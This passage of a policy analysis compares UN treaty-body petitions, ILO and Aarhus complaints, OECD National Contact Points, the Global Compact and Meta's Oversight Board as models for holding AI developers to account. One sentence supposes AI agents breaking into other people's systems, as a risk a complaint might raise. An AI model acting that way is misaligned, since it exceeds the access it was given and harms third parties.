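The simplified reporting procedure was partly meant to deal with such formulaic reports. A question about deaths in one prison is harder to answer with a list of statutes than a general request for information on torture. The Committee against Torture invented the procedure, and its representative told the chairs in June 2026 that the procedure had made the dialogues more focused and practical. Finland's national human rights institution (Finland's NHRI, 2026) also favours it and suggests that committees make fewer recommendations so that governments can act on them.

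The procedure was also supposed to bring in more reports, but the secretariat conceded that it had arguably failed. Many states that receive questions from the Human Rights Committee miss the one-year deadline for answering. Gün Kut, of the racial discrimination committee, told the chairs to scrap the procedure. In his view, the last concluding observations already set out what a government should cover in its next report and when to send it, so a committee needs to add only a short list of newer themes.

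Kut is right about the number of reports, but he does not address the Committee against Torture's point about their quality. Writing good questions takes work, because someone in Geneva has to study the country before the government has written anything. According to ISHR, the General Assembly's budget committee has cut 18 posts, or 16 per cent of those that support the treaty bodies. The committee on economic and social rights has stopped offering the procedure for lack of resources. Kut's committee now offers it only to states with long-overdue reports, as an incentive, and states that report on time feel penalised for doing so.

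The chairs had also agreed on a fixed calendar under which each committee would review every state once in eight years. Governments and NGOs would know the date long in advance, and a state could not postpone its review by failing to submit a report. But the secretariat calculated that, with the meeting time available in 2026, one round of reviews would take about 18 years on average, so many years could pass before a committee asked about an abuse.

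A fixed calendar also requires committees to review states that submit no report. They can do this using NGO and UN material, whether or not the state sends a delegation. The prospect of such a review may prompt a government to report. In 2024 and 2025, however, only one committee reviewed a state without a report. Hundreds of reports are already waiting, so reviewing a state that has not reported lengthens the wait for those that have.

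In March 2026 the disability committee began a more modest pilot for the poorest countries and small island states, in which it schedules the dialogue as soon as a state's first report arrives. This removes a round of written questions that a small ministry might take a year to answer, but it doesn't address states that never send a first report.

The Universal Periodic Review already has the fixed calendar that the treaty bodies want. It can keep to one because its reviewers have less work to do. They are diplomats sent by their governments, and they don't have to agree on a detailed legal assessment of each country. But the review still needs UN staff to prepare the documents. ISHR reports that in December 2025 the deputy human rights chief warned that the funding and staff projected for 2026 would drastically limit the UN's ability to deliver reviews on schedule.

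## How petitions against states work

Petitions, unlike periodic reports, are requests for a supervisory body to judge a single case. The main example is the Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in force since 1976, which lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. The Committee's experts both review states' reports and decide petitions.

A state has to accept the Protocol separately from the Covenant. The Protocol had 116 parties in March 2026, 59 fewer than the Covenant, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session, Adopts Annual Report* (2026). Northeastern University School of Law also counted 116 parties in September 2021, so the number has not grown in more than four years. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries that are home to most frontier developers, has accepted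 the Protocol, so nobody can use it against either government.

### Getting a petition admitted

Only an individual who claims to be the victim of a violation can complain, and only against a state that had jurisdiction over them. A relative or lawyer can complain on behalf of someone who is in prison or missing, but an organisation cannot complain in its own name. A Portuguese hospital with a grievance about a Californian developer would probably meet neither condition, since it is not an individual and is outside American jurisdiction.

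The petition must also meet several conditions of admissibility:

- it concerns a right in the Covenant
- it is signed, and does not abuse the right to complain
- no comparable international body is examining the same matter
- the petitioner has tried the remedies available at home, unless these are useless or unreasonably slow

The last condition gives the state a chance to correct its own mistake, but meeting it can add years before a petition reaches Geneva. Atlas of Torture warns that a committee may reject a petition that arrives after a long delay, so petitioners should write promptly once they have met the condition.

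UN staff screen petitions before a committee formally registers them. The treaty bodies together registered 306 petitions in 2025, according to the UN human rights office's *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026). Another 616 had passed a first screening and were waiting for further analysis or registration at the end of the year.

### From the state's reply to the follow-up

Once a petition is registered, the Human Rights Committee sends it to the state, which has six months to reply. The petitioner can then comment on the reply. The Committee decides on admissibility and substance together except in exceptional circumstances, according to its report on its methods.

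A decision can take years, so the Committee can make an interim request, asking the state not to do anything irreversible in the meantime, such as deport or execute the petitioner. OHCHR reports that 166 of the 306 petitions the treaty bodies registered in 2025 came with an interim request. For someone facing deportation to a country that tortures prisoners, this request may matter more than the eventual decision.

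The Committee cannot enforce its interim requests either. In 1999 the Philippines executed three men while their petition was before the Committee, which had asked it to wait. The Committee called this a grave breach of the Protocol and could do little more. An AI body would have a better chance with requests that are easy to honour, such as asking a developer to keep its logs of an incident until the body has examined the petition.

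A working group drafts the decisions before each session. In February 2026 it had four days instead of the usual five and adopted 22 drafts covering 42 petitions, according to UN Geneva's *Human Right Committee Opens One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The full Committee then discusses the drafts in private, relying almost entirely on written material. It calls its findings "views", and if it finds a violation, it also says what the state should do, such as release a prisoner, pay compensation or change a law.

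In March 2026 the Committee decided 34 petitions on their substance and found a violation in every one. It declared 11 others inadmissible and discontinued 20. For the session in mid-2025, its annual report gives 37 violations in 38 decisions on substance. UN Geneva (2025) reported 25 violations in 26 decisions when that session ended, but by either count the state won only once. Many weak petitions are screened out or declared inadmissible before the Committee considers their substance, so these figures don't show that nearly all petitions are justified.

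The state then has 180 days to say what it has done. A member of the Committee follows up, and the Committee grades the answers from A to E, as it does for reports. According to the CCPR Centre, the share of A grades rose slightly in 2024 and no state received a D, the grade for not cooperating. The treaty bodies had 1,784 cases under follow-up at the end of 2025, while the Committee's follow-up reports in March 2026 covered 14 cases.

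A state can also answer politely and do nothing. According to a 2023 follow-up report by the Human Rights Committee, one government published the Committee's finding on its justice ministry's website. It then said that it had long had reservations about the Committee's position on whether the state could return confiscated property only to its own citizens, and that it planned no further measures. The Committee sometimes suspends the follow-up dialogue when a state does not carry out a finding. MENA Rights Group and other organisations object that this leaves victims with nobody to turn to. The objection seems sound, since the Committee then gives up its remaining means of pressure where states have resisted most.

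### *Toonen v. Australia*

Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner in Tasmania, sent his petition to the Human Rights Committee on 25 December 1991, the day the Protocol took effect for Australia. Tasmania was the only Australian state where sex between consenting men was still a crime, even in private. The Committee's *Toonen v. Australia* (1994) records that the last prosecution was in 1984. But in 1988 Tasmania's Director of Public Prosecutions had announced that he would prosecute if he had enough evidence.

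Since nobody had prosecuted Toonen, the Committee first had to decide whether he was a victim. It accepted that the threat of enforcement, and the law's effect on officials and public opinion, had harmed him personally. Toonen argued that he had no remedy at home because Tasmania's parliament was deeply divided over repeal and Australian courts would not apply a treaty that was not part of Australian law. The federal government did not contest admissibility, and the Committee admitted the petition on 5 November 1992.

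The federal government conceded in its September 1993 reply that the law arbitrarily interfered with Toonen's privacy. It also passed on the arguments of the Tasmanian government, which denied any violation and defended the law on moral grounds and as a protection against HIV. The Committee therefore heard the case for the law from a government that did not believe in it. A home state answering a petition about one of its AI developers could likewise pass on the company's arguments without adopting them.

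The Committee gave its finding on 31 March 1994, 27 months after Toonen wrote. It saw no evidence that the law helped to control HIV, and it noted the federal government's point that such laws drive people at risk underground. The Committee also reasoned that Tasmania could hardly consider the law essential to protecting morals if the state did not enforce it. It refused to treat morality as a purely domestic matter, because that would let states put a great many laws beyond its review. It found a violation of the right to privacy, said that repealing the law would be an effective remedy and asked Australia to report back within 90 days.

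Australia had also asked whether the Covenant's ban on discrimination covered sexual orientation as an "other status". The Committee answered that "sex" already included sexual orientation, but did not decide whether Tasmania had discriminated. One member, Bertil Wennergren, wrote separately that it had.

Before the end of 1994, the federal parliament passed the Human Rights (Sexual Conduct) Act, which protected the private sexual conduct of consenting adults throughout the country. Tasmania kept its law until 1997, when Toonen and a fellow campaigner, Rodney Croome, were using the new Act to challenge it in Australia's High Court. The Committee considers Australia's response satisfactory, according to Remedy Australia, a group that tracks how the country responds to such findings.

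The case succeeded, but under unusually good conditions. The federal government agreed with the petitioner, and the finding helped it act against a state government that disagreed. The Australian states make most criminal law, but the federal parliament can legislate to carry out a treaty. Three years later the Committee found that Australia had arbitrarily detained a Cambodian asylum seeker for more than four years and owed him compensation. The federal government rejected that finding, which went against its own policy.

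### Unions, environmental groups and factual records

The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association can examine complaints about union rights without the separate consent of the state concerned. The ILO's Governing Body created the Committee in 1951, and it hears complaints even against states that have not ratified the relevant conventions. The Committee reasons that a state accepts the principle of freedom of association when it joins the ILO, because the principle is in the ILO's constitution. Unions, employers' organisations and governments can complain, but individuals cannot. Complainants do not have to go through the national courts first, though the Committee may wait for a court's ruling. Government, employer and worker members decide the complaints under an independent chair.

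In 2002 the main American union federation and a Mexican one used this procedure against the United States, which has ratified neither of the two principal conventions on union rights. The US Supreme Court had just ruled that a worker fired for supporting a union could not receive back pay because he was in the country illegally. The American government defended the ruling before the Committee. In 2003 the Committee concluded that the penalties still available against such employers were too weak and invited the government to consider changing the law, but Congress did not change it.

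The ILO's procedure drew the United States into a dispute over rules it had never ratified, which the Optional Protocol could not do. A petition body for AI could try the same approach by attaching itself to an organisation that the United States and China already belong to. But the ILO could rely on a specific principle in its constitution, and no existing organisation has an equally clear principle about AI safety.

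The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which covers much of Europe and part of Central Asia, gives people rights to environmental information, to a say in environmental decisions and to a hearing in court. Any member of the public, including an environmental group, may complain to its compliance committee without having suffered harm. The committee's nine independent experts question both sides in open session. They take domestic remedies into account but can proceed if a petitioner has not used them all. Allowing complaints from people who have not been harmed would suit AI risks that threaten many people slightly, or that have not yet injured anyone.

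The Aarhus committee's findings go to a meeting of the convention's parties, where governments decide whether to endorse them. In 2008 ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained that the European Union made it nearly impossible for campaign groups to challenge its decisions in its own courts. The committee agreed in the final part of its findings in 2017. The EU then asked the other parties merely to "take note" of the finding. They refused to weaken the text, which kept the complaint active, and all the parties postponed the decision for four years. In October 2021 the EU widened the right to ask its institutions to review their decisions, and the parties endorsed the finding, almost thirteen years after the complaint.

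Canada, Mexico and the United States set up the Commission for Environmental Cooperation in 1994 alongside their free trade agreement. It was open to more petitioners than the Optional Protocol but offered them less at the end of the process. Any person or non-governmental organisation in the three countries could claim that one of the governments was failing to enforce its own environmental law. A Canadian could therefore complain about Mexico, whereas the Optional Protocol would have required the complainant to be under Mexican jurisdiction.

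The most a petitioner could obtain was a "factual record". This set out the history of the matter, what the law required and what the government had done, but did not conclude whether the government had broken its obligations. The commission's staff could recommend a record, but two of the three environment ministers had to vote for it, and then vote again to publish it. In one case, environmental groups complained that the United States never enforced its law on migratory birds against loggers anywhere in the country, but the ministers confined the record to two incidents in California.

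A bare statement of facts can still be useful. In 1998 two community groups complained about a lead smelter in Tijuana whose owner had returned to the United States and left the waste behind. The factual record appeared in 2002, and in 2004 the Mexican authorities agreed to a clean-up. The residents had also campaigned for years, so the agreement was not due to the record alone, but the record gave them an official account of the contamination that Mexico could not easily dismiss.

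Factual records might suit AI incidents well, because outsiders often don't know what a developer's system did or when the developer noticed. But the commission's voting rule would be a poor one to copy, since it gave the accused government a vote on the inquiry. The trade agreement that took effect in 2020 partly improved the rule by requiring the commission to publish a finished record unless two governments object.

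### Missing evidence, delay, reprisals and harassment

None of the bodies described here can seize documents. The Human Rights Committee compensates with a rule of evidence, which it applied in 1982 to the disappearance of Eduardo Bleier, whom the Uruguayan authorities had arrested in 1975. Uruguay denied holding him but gave no proper explanation. The Committee held that his family could not bear the whole burden of proof when only the state had access to the evidence, and it accepted their well-supported account. The Committee on Freedom of Association warns a government that has not replied that it will decide the case at its next meeting, even without a reply. The Aarhus committee can examine both sides in public, and the North American commission could commission its own experts.

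Uruguay's government could find out what had happened to a man in its own custody, but an AI developer's home state might truthfully answer that it had no access to the developer's logs. For the Uruguay rule to work for AI incidents, the body hearing the petition would have to treat the company's failure to answer as the state's own, or expect the state to use its own law to obtain the logs.

Delay is a bigger problem for the treaty bodies. The petitions before the Human Rights Committee in March 2026 dated from as early as 2017, according to UN Geneva, and ISHR tells petitioners to expect to wait at least three to five years. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Holds Emergency Meeting with States Parties* (2025) reports a backlog of more than 1,000 petitions. The Committee adopted over 450 decisions on petitions in 2024, a record, but it disposed of only 131 petitions in its two sessions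 between mid-2025 and March 2026, including those it discontinued. At that rate, a backlog of 1,000 would take seven to eight years to clear.

More meetings alone would not solve this, because staff must prepare each case before the Committee can decide it. ISHR and other groups point out that the UN's funding formula allows 1.3 hours of meeting time for each registered petition but nothing for the work before registration, which takes 6.8 hours on average. The Human Rights Guide explains that the Committee tries to limit the damage by grouping similar cases and taking urgent ones first, such as those of people facing deportation and possible torture. The Committee on Freedom of Association also prioritizes cases involving a unionist's life or liberty. The North American agreement gave governments 30 days to reply, or 60 in exceptional cases, but set no deadline for the ministers' vote.

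Petitioners can also face retaliation at home. Toonen told the Committee that he lost his job as general manager of the Tasmanian AIDS Council in July 1993. He said the state's health department had threatened to cut off the council's funding unless it dismissed him, and that his petition was part of the reason. The Committee included his account in its decision but made no finding on it.

The Human Rights Committee can withhold a petitioner's name from the public, but the state has to know who is complaining in order to answer. Under the ILO procedure, a union signs the complaint, so a worker does not have to. The North American commission could keep a petitioner's identity confidential, and the Aarhus committee can too. In 2021 the parties to the Aarhus Convention created a special rapporteur to respond quickly when someone suffers harassment for using the convention. They also voted to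 suspend Belarus's privileges under the convention over its closure of Ecohome, an environmental group that had campaigned against nuclear power. An AI body would need similar protection for petitioners who work for a developer. The simplest way to provide it would be to let a union or campaign group sign for them.

Some people may use petitions to harass. The Optional Protocol guards against this by requiring a victim and excluding abusive complaints. The Aarhus committee, which requires no victim, rejects petitions that are abusive or manifestly unreasonable. The Committee on Freedom of Association wants signed complaints with evidence of specific infringements, and can reject purely political ones.

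The North American agreement had the test most relevant to AI. A petition had to appear aimed at promoting enforcement "rather than at harassing industry". Under the commission's guidelines, its staff considered whether the petition focused on a particular company instead of the government's conduct, especially if the petitioner was a competitor that could profit from it. A few AI developers compete for the same customers, and each has engineers who could write a convincing complaint about another's safety practices. Such a complaint might be accurate, and a rival may be one of the few outsiders able to spot the problem. Requiring petitioners to disclose their commercial interests would therefore be better than barring competitors.

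## How companies are reported on and complained about

Companies do not ratify treaties, so the bodies that supervise them rely on promises made by governments or by the companies themselves. Governments run the main complaint system under the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The UN Global Compact collects annual reports from companies that choose to join. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds a board and has promised to obey its decisions, but only those on individual posts.

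### Complaints to a National Contact Point

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, first adopted in 1976, are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, labour, the environment and bribery. People can complain that a company has ignored the guidelines even if it never signed them. Each of the 52 governments that have endorsed them must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and, since 2000, has also heard complaints.

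Individuals or organisations from any country may complain to a contact point about a company that operates in or from the contact point's country, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). The Portuguese hospital from the earlier example, which could not use the Optional Protocol, could therefore complain about the Californian developer to the American contact point. It could also complain to the Portuguese one if the developer did business in Portugal. The two offices would then agree on which should lead. In 2025 contact points closed 15 cases in which the company was based in one participating country and the problem arose in another. The office in the company's home country handled two-thirds of them.

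The contact point makes an initial assessment of who is complaining and why, whether there is evidence, and how the company is connected to the problem. Accepting a complaint does not mean that the company did anything wrong. The contact point then offers its "good offices", usually mediation, to help the two sides reach an agreement.

At the end, the contact point publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations. Some contact points also issue a "determination" of whether the company observed the guidelines. Contact points are then expected to check, often a year later, whether the company has done what it agreed to or what they recommended.

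A company can refuse to take part, and the contact point cannot summon its managers or seize its files. The contact point can still publish a final statement, as Norway's did in 2013 after a complaint against NBIM, which manages the country's sovereign wealth fund, about investment in the Korean company POSCO's steel project in India. OECD Watch's *Quarterly Case Update June 2013* (2013) reports that the Norwegian contact point criticised NBIM for violating the guidelines and refusing to cooperate, while a Dutch pension fund that faced a related complaint reached an agreement.

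Refusal sometimes has consequences for a company beyond bad publicity. The OECD reports that about 17 per cent of contact points tell the officials who decide on export credits or trade support how a company behaved in a case. In 2015 Canada's contact point said that the government would take China Gold's failure to respond into account if the company applied for such support. A contact point can't impose penalties itself, but another part of the same government may be able to withhold support. This would matter little to a frontier developer that doesn't need export credits, but it might matter more to one that wanted diplomats' help selling abroad.

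### Uber and the drivers it blocked

On 6 April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, a federation of drivers' groups, complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber. Uber is a Californian company but runs its international business from Amsterdam. The drivers said Uber had not properly examined the risks to their health, safety, earnings and hours anywhere in the world. They also objected to Uber "deactivating" drivers, or blocking them from the app and so from their work, and said the company had not monitored how the pandemic affected them.

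The contact point offered mediation, but the two sides could not agree on the terms of reference, so mediation never began. The contact point then examined the complaint and published its final statement on 21 May 2025, more than four years after the drivers complained.

The contact point found that Uber had failed to observe the guidelines. Uber had not done enough to address a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage. Its deactivations of drivers fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and means of appeal, particularly given the risks of letting algorithms make such decisions and the allegations of racial bias. It had also not involved drivers enough in decisions that affected them. The contact point made recommendations, including on a living wage, and planned to follow up on them a year later.

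The case shows that a contact point can examine an automated system and identify what is wrong with how a company uses it. But the complaint was about how Uber treated people, which an official can assess from policies and testimony. It is harder for an office with a staff of one or two to judge whether a developer tested a model well enough before releasing it.

None of the cases described in the OECD's report for 2025 concerns a frontier developer. But complaints in the sector that includes social media and AI companies are increasing, and made up 13 of the 120 received that year, nearly double their usual share.

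In June 2023 two French members of parliament complained about Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean clothing retailer. China has not endorsed the guidelines and has no contact point, but the French office could act because Shein sold its products in France. Shein took part in mediation, but it failed, and in September 2025 the office found that Shein had broken several provisions. Shein disputed the finding. A complaint about a Chinese AI developer could take the same route through any participating country where the developer does business.

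The other case came from Myanmar. In 2021 SOMO, a Dutch research group, complained to the Norwegian contact point about Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, on behalf of 474 local organisations. Telenor had decided to sell its Myanmar business to a Lebanese investment group, and the organisations said Telenor had not properly considered the risks of the sale. Because SOMO filed the complaint, the Myanmar groups did not have to appear in it.

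In mediation, the two sides reached a memorandum of understanding to commission an independent study and explore a fund or similar scheme to protect people at risk because of their digital records. They then fell out over the scheme. In December 2025, more than four years after the complaint was filed, the contact point found that Telenor had not done enough to examine the human rights risks. It recommended that the company keep working on the scheme and help to support the people affected. The finding came too late to affect the sale, and a similar finding against an AI developer would come too late to recall a model whose weights had already been published.

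### What the 2023 revision and the AI guidance added

Governments revised the guidelines in 2023. Under the new text, companies should look for harm from the technology they develop, finance, sell, license or use, including how they collect and use data. Every contact point must also undergo periodic peer review, which had been voluntary. OECD Watch, a network of more than 100 campaign groups that follows the system closely, writes in *Demanding more from National Contact Points* that the revision raised expectations for how contact points should help people obtain a remedy.

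In 2026 the OECD adopted guidance on due diligence for AI. Due diligence means that a company looks for the harm it might cause, prevents or reduces it, checks whether this worked, tells the public and helps to put right any damage. The guidance does not create a new complaint procedure, but a contact point could use it to judge a complaint. The Portuguese hospital could then ask whether the developer had considered that its agents might break into other people's systems, and what it had done about that risk, rather than rely on a general charge of carelessness.

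OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* welcomes the guidance's emphasis on consulting the people whom AI affects. It also criticizes the guidance for giving too few examples of the harm AI can do and for not addressing governments as users, and possible misusers, of the technology. The omission of governments would matter in a case about a developer that had supplied a model to a repressive state.

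### How often a complaint brings an agreement or a remedy

Contact points closed 56 cases in 2025, according to the OECD. They rejected 26 at the initial assessment and took up 30. Mediation took place in 12 of those 30, and three of the 12 ended in agreement. The OECD counts seven agreements for the year, so the parties presumably reached the other four without formal mediation. Counting all seven, one in eight closed cases produced an agreement.

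Contact points accepted 86 per cent of the cases brought by NGOs and 63 per cent of those from trade unions, but only 39 per cent of those from individuals. An NGO usually knows what evidence a contact point needs, while a person with a grievance against a bank may not. The overall acceptance rate will probably fall further, because individuals sent 71 per cent of the new complaints in 2025, when the total was more than double the previous record.

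In the 23 cases that ended without agreement, contact points nearly always made recommendations. In seven of these cases they also issued determinations, which are rulings on whether the company was at fault, and all seven went against the company. But only seven of the 52 contact points have issued any determination in the past three years. In most countries, then, a complainant who fails to get an agreement can hope for recommendations to the company but not a determination.

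The company's refusal to mediate was the main reason in 39 per cent of the cases without agreement, down from 64 per cent in 2023. More companies are agreeing to mediate, but the share of mediated cases that ended in agreement fell from 73 per cent to 25 per cent over the same two years. Perhaps the companies that used to refuse now attend but concede nothing. There are only about a dozen mediations a year, so chance could also explain much of the fall.

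The counts by the OECD and OECD Watch are easiest to compare for 2018. By the OECD's figures, contact points concluded 34 cases that year, of which 11 reached mediation and four ended in some kind of agreement. OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) found that two complaints from NGOs had brought a remedy. The OECD could report a success rate of 36 per cent by counting only mediated cases, although 12 per cent of all concluded cases ended in agreement.

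The gap arises partly because the OECD includes complaints from unions and individuals, while OECD Watch covers only those from NGOs and communities. They also measure different results. The OECD counts agreements, which a company can sign without carrying out, while OECD Watch checks whether a complaint brought a remedy. OECD Watch's *Out of 18 OECD Guidelines complaints filed in 2017* (2018) reports that 13 of the 18 NGO and community cases concluded in 2017 brought no remedy.

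A case against Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar, shows how hard it is to count agreements. Three NGOs complained in 2019 about its dealings with a Thai sugar company accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. Mediation failed, and in January 2022 the British contact point found that Bonsucro had broken the guidelines when it readmitted the company as a member. The contact point followed up in September 2024. The two sides resumed talks on their own in January 2025 and reached an agreement. The case had closed without one three years earlier, so a count made then would have recorded a failure. OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* deals with this by listing agreements reached outside the process separately. It reports one of these and three reached through contact points.

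OECD Watch wants binding laws, so it has a reason to stress failure, while the OECD has a reason to stress progress. But there is very little evidence even in the OECD's own follow-up figures that final statements change what companies do. Contact points had planned to follow up 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, yet they reported following up recommendations in only six cases in 2025. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of those cases and none in two others. In the remaining two, the contact point drew no conclusion.

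A lack of money explains some of this. Contact points have fewer than two full-time staff on average, and the smallest has a tenth of a full-time post. Cases concluded in 2025 took 29 months on average, about twice the recommended time but six months less than the year before. OECD Watch thinks that a small minority of contact points do the job well and that most give neither side a real incentive to take part. Its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) argues that no improvement to the contact points can make up for standards that are voluntary. That is probably right where a company has much to lose by complying. The Bonsucro case suggests that a critical finding can still help complainants who can keep up the pressure for years.

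### The Global Compact and its annual reports

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, relies on reports rather than complaints. To join, a company's chief executive signs a letter promising to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The company must publish a "communication on progress" every year, which since 2023 has largely meant answering a standard online questionnaire. More than 20,000 companies take part.

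Nobody routinely checks whether the answers are true. If a company misses the deadline, the Compact first marks it as "non-communicating" on its public list and eventually removes it. It has removed thousands of companies, many of them small, that may have lost interest. A removed company can no longer call itself a participant but can apply to rejoin.

Removal is a mild sanction, but companies are removed for failing to report, not for misconduct. A mining company that pollutes a river stays on the list if it files its questionnaire. The Compact also accepts allegations of "systematic or egregious" abuse and passes them on to the company for a reply. It may mark a company that refuses to discuss the matter as non-communicating. The Compact does not investigate the allegation or compensate anyone, so it offers a complainant even less than a contact point does.

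Large companies with good reputations may be the most likely to join the Compact, so simply comparing members with non-members would make it look more effective than it is. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash tried to allow for this in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), which followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. After adjusting for factors that led companies to join, they found that members did better than non-members only on superficial measures and did worse on the costly ones that mattered most. They argue that the Compact lets companies benefit from the UN's reputation while nobody monitors what they do.

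Jun Li and Di Wu found less uniform results in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (2020). They counted news reports of harmful incidents before and after companies joined. Reported incidents fell at privately held companies but not at those listed on a stock exchange, which Li and Wu attribute to conflict between shareholders and others with an interest in the company. News reports are an imperfect measure because journalists cover some companies more than others, but they have the advantage that the company does not write them.

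Neither study gives much reason to think that unchecked annual reports improve conduct. The ILO at least requires governments to show their reports to unions and employers, who can contradict them. The Global Compact has no such rule, and the OECD's voluntary reporting framework for AI developers also relies on what companies choose to disclose.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike contact points, Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can review the company's decisions to remove a post or leave it up. Users of Facebook, Instagram or Threads can ask for a review once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board selects a small number of cases and publishes its reasoning.

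The Oversight Board's rulings on posts are binding on Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). No treaty or statute requires Meta to obey the rulings, but it promised in advance to do so. In the case *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, Meta had left up a deepfake video of a British local politician. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and ordered Meta to remove it.

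Such a ruling decides what happens to one video. The Board can only recommend that Meta change the rule behind it, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days. In 2026 the Board proposed separate rules for all AI-generated content, which would have affected a vast number of posts. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists the response, dated 8 May 2026, as "No Further Action". Meta has therefore accepted binding rulings on single posts, which each burden it little, but still makes the final decision on rule changes that could burden it heavily.

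Meta can also leave a recommendation undecided, which is less clear than refusing it. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, and the Board criticised the overhaul that April (Reuters, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). The Board recommended, among other things, removing the word "transgenderism" from the policy. Although this amounts to deleting a word, Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether the change was feasible. Its list still gave the same answer a year later.

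The Oversight Board and Meta both publish high figures for how many of the Board's recommendations Meta follows. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that 74 per cent of the 317 recommendations it had made since 2021 were ones Meta had implemented, was working on, or described as something it already did. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 80 per cent of the 326 it had answered by the end of 2025, but this counts every recommendation that Meta had committed to implementing or whose feasibility it had agreed to explore, presumably including the one about "transgenderism".

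Neither figure shows how many recommendations Meta has carried out, but an appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 gives the status of 89 of them. Of these, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and two needed no further updates. "Complete" can mean that Meta carried out only part of what the Board asked. The list covers just over a quarter of the 326 recommendations, so it does not give a completion rate for the whole period.

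A committee of Board members checks Meta's claims against public information and internal company data. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes seven categories, which distinguish changes confirmed by published information from those that Meta only reports. This method is better than the Global Compact's, but the 74 per cent figure in the annual report combines both kinds of change. An AI body that used the method should publish a separate figure for each.

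The Board now also says in advance what would count as proof that a request has been met. In one case, it asked Meta to show labels on manipulated media in the user's own language, and said it would consider this done when Meta published a list of the languages in which the labels were available. A reader could then check the result without relying on Meta or the Board.

Some changes seem to have followed from the Board's work. The Board says Meta started labelling AI-generated content in response to its recommendations. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company now gives users more specific notices when it removes posts after governments report them as illegal. Over a year, the rate of notification rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. These improvements are useful, but Meta measured them itself and might have made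 some of them anyway.

Critics object that Meta pays for the Board. Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board, and in 2024 it pledged at least $30 million a year for three years. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the funding through 2028, for an undisclosed amount. Meta also chose many of the first members, though the Board now recruits its own.

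One of those founding members argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that the money has not compromised the Board's independence. The essay still recommends that a similar body for AI draw on an industry-wide fund and choose its own members. The Board's criticism of the 2025 overhaul supports the claim that members speak freely. But a sponsor that can set the Board's remit and let its funding run out does not need to influence individual rulings. The Board did not take up a case on how Meta disables accounts until about five years after it began work, although losing an account is usually worse for a user than losing a post.

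An industry fund would make the body less dependent on any one company, but companies could still leave the fund together. The body would also have to deal with AI models instead of posts. Meta can restore a post in minutes, and anyone can see that it has done so. The closest equivalents for a frontier developer are narrow orders, such as one to restore a researcher's access to a model. A developer might promise in advance to obey such orders, but it is much less likely to give outsiders a binding say over whether it trains or releases its next model.

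## Why a finding without a penalty might change conduct

Australia acted on the Human Rights Committee's finding about Tasmania's sex law but rejected its finding about the detained Cambodian asylum seeker. The Committee could not have punished Australia for ignoring either. International relations scholars have several explanations for why governments act on such findings, and disagree mainly about how much a government will give up when nobody can force it to.

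### Unclear rules and weak ministries

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states rarely break treaties on purpose, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow established rules out of habit, and no ministry has time to reassess whether every obligation is worth keeping. They admit that nobody can prove that states generally comply, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

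Some scholars trace many breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required governments to report their yearly consumption of chemicals that damage it, such as CFCs. Four years later, only about half of the parties had fully complied with this requirement. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that didn't know how to collect the data. Training could help these countries produce the missing figures in a way that threats would not have.

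For the remaining cases, Chayes and Chayes rely on persistent questioning, which they call "jawboning". The government must justify its conduct, and others examine its reasons in public and in private until it has no excuse left. It must then either obey or openly defy a rule it has accepted, "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state".

Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A treaty with the United States on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, but this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government claimed the radar tracked objects in space. After years of argument, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had also linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, so embarrassment was not the only pressure on Moscow.

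### Treaties that require little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only show that governments choose easy treaties. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. After a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals, the orchestras in her district still play as accurately as those in a rival district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

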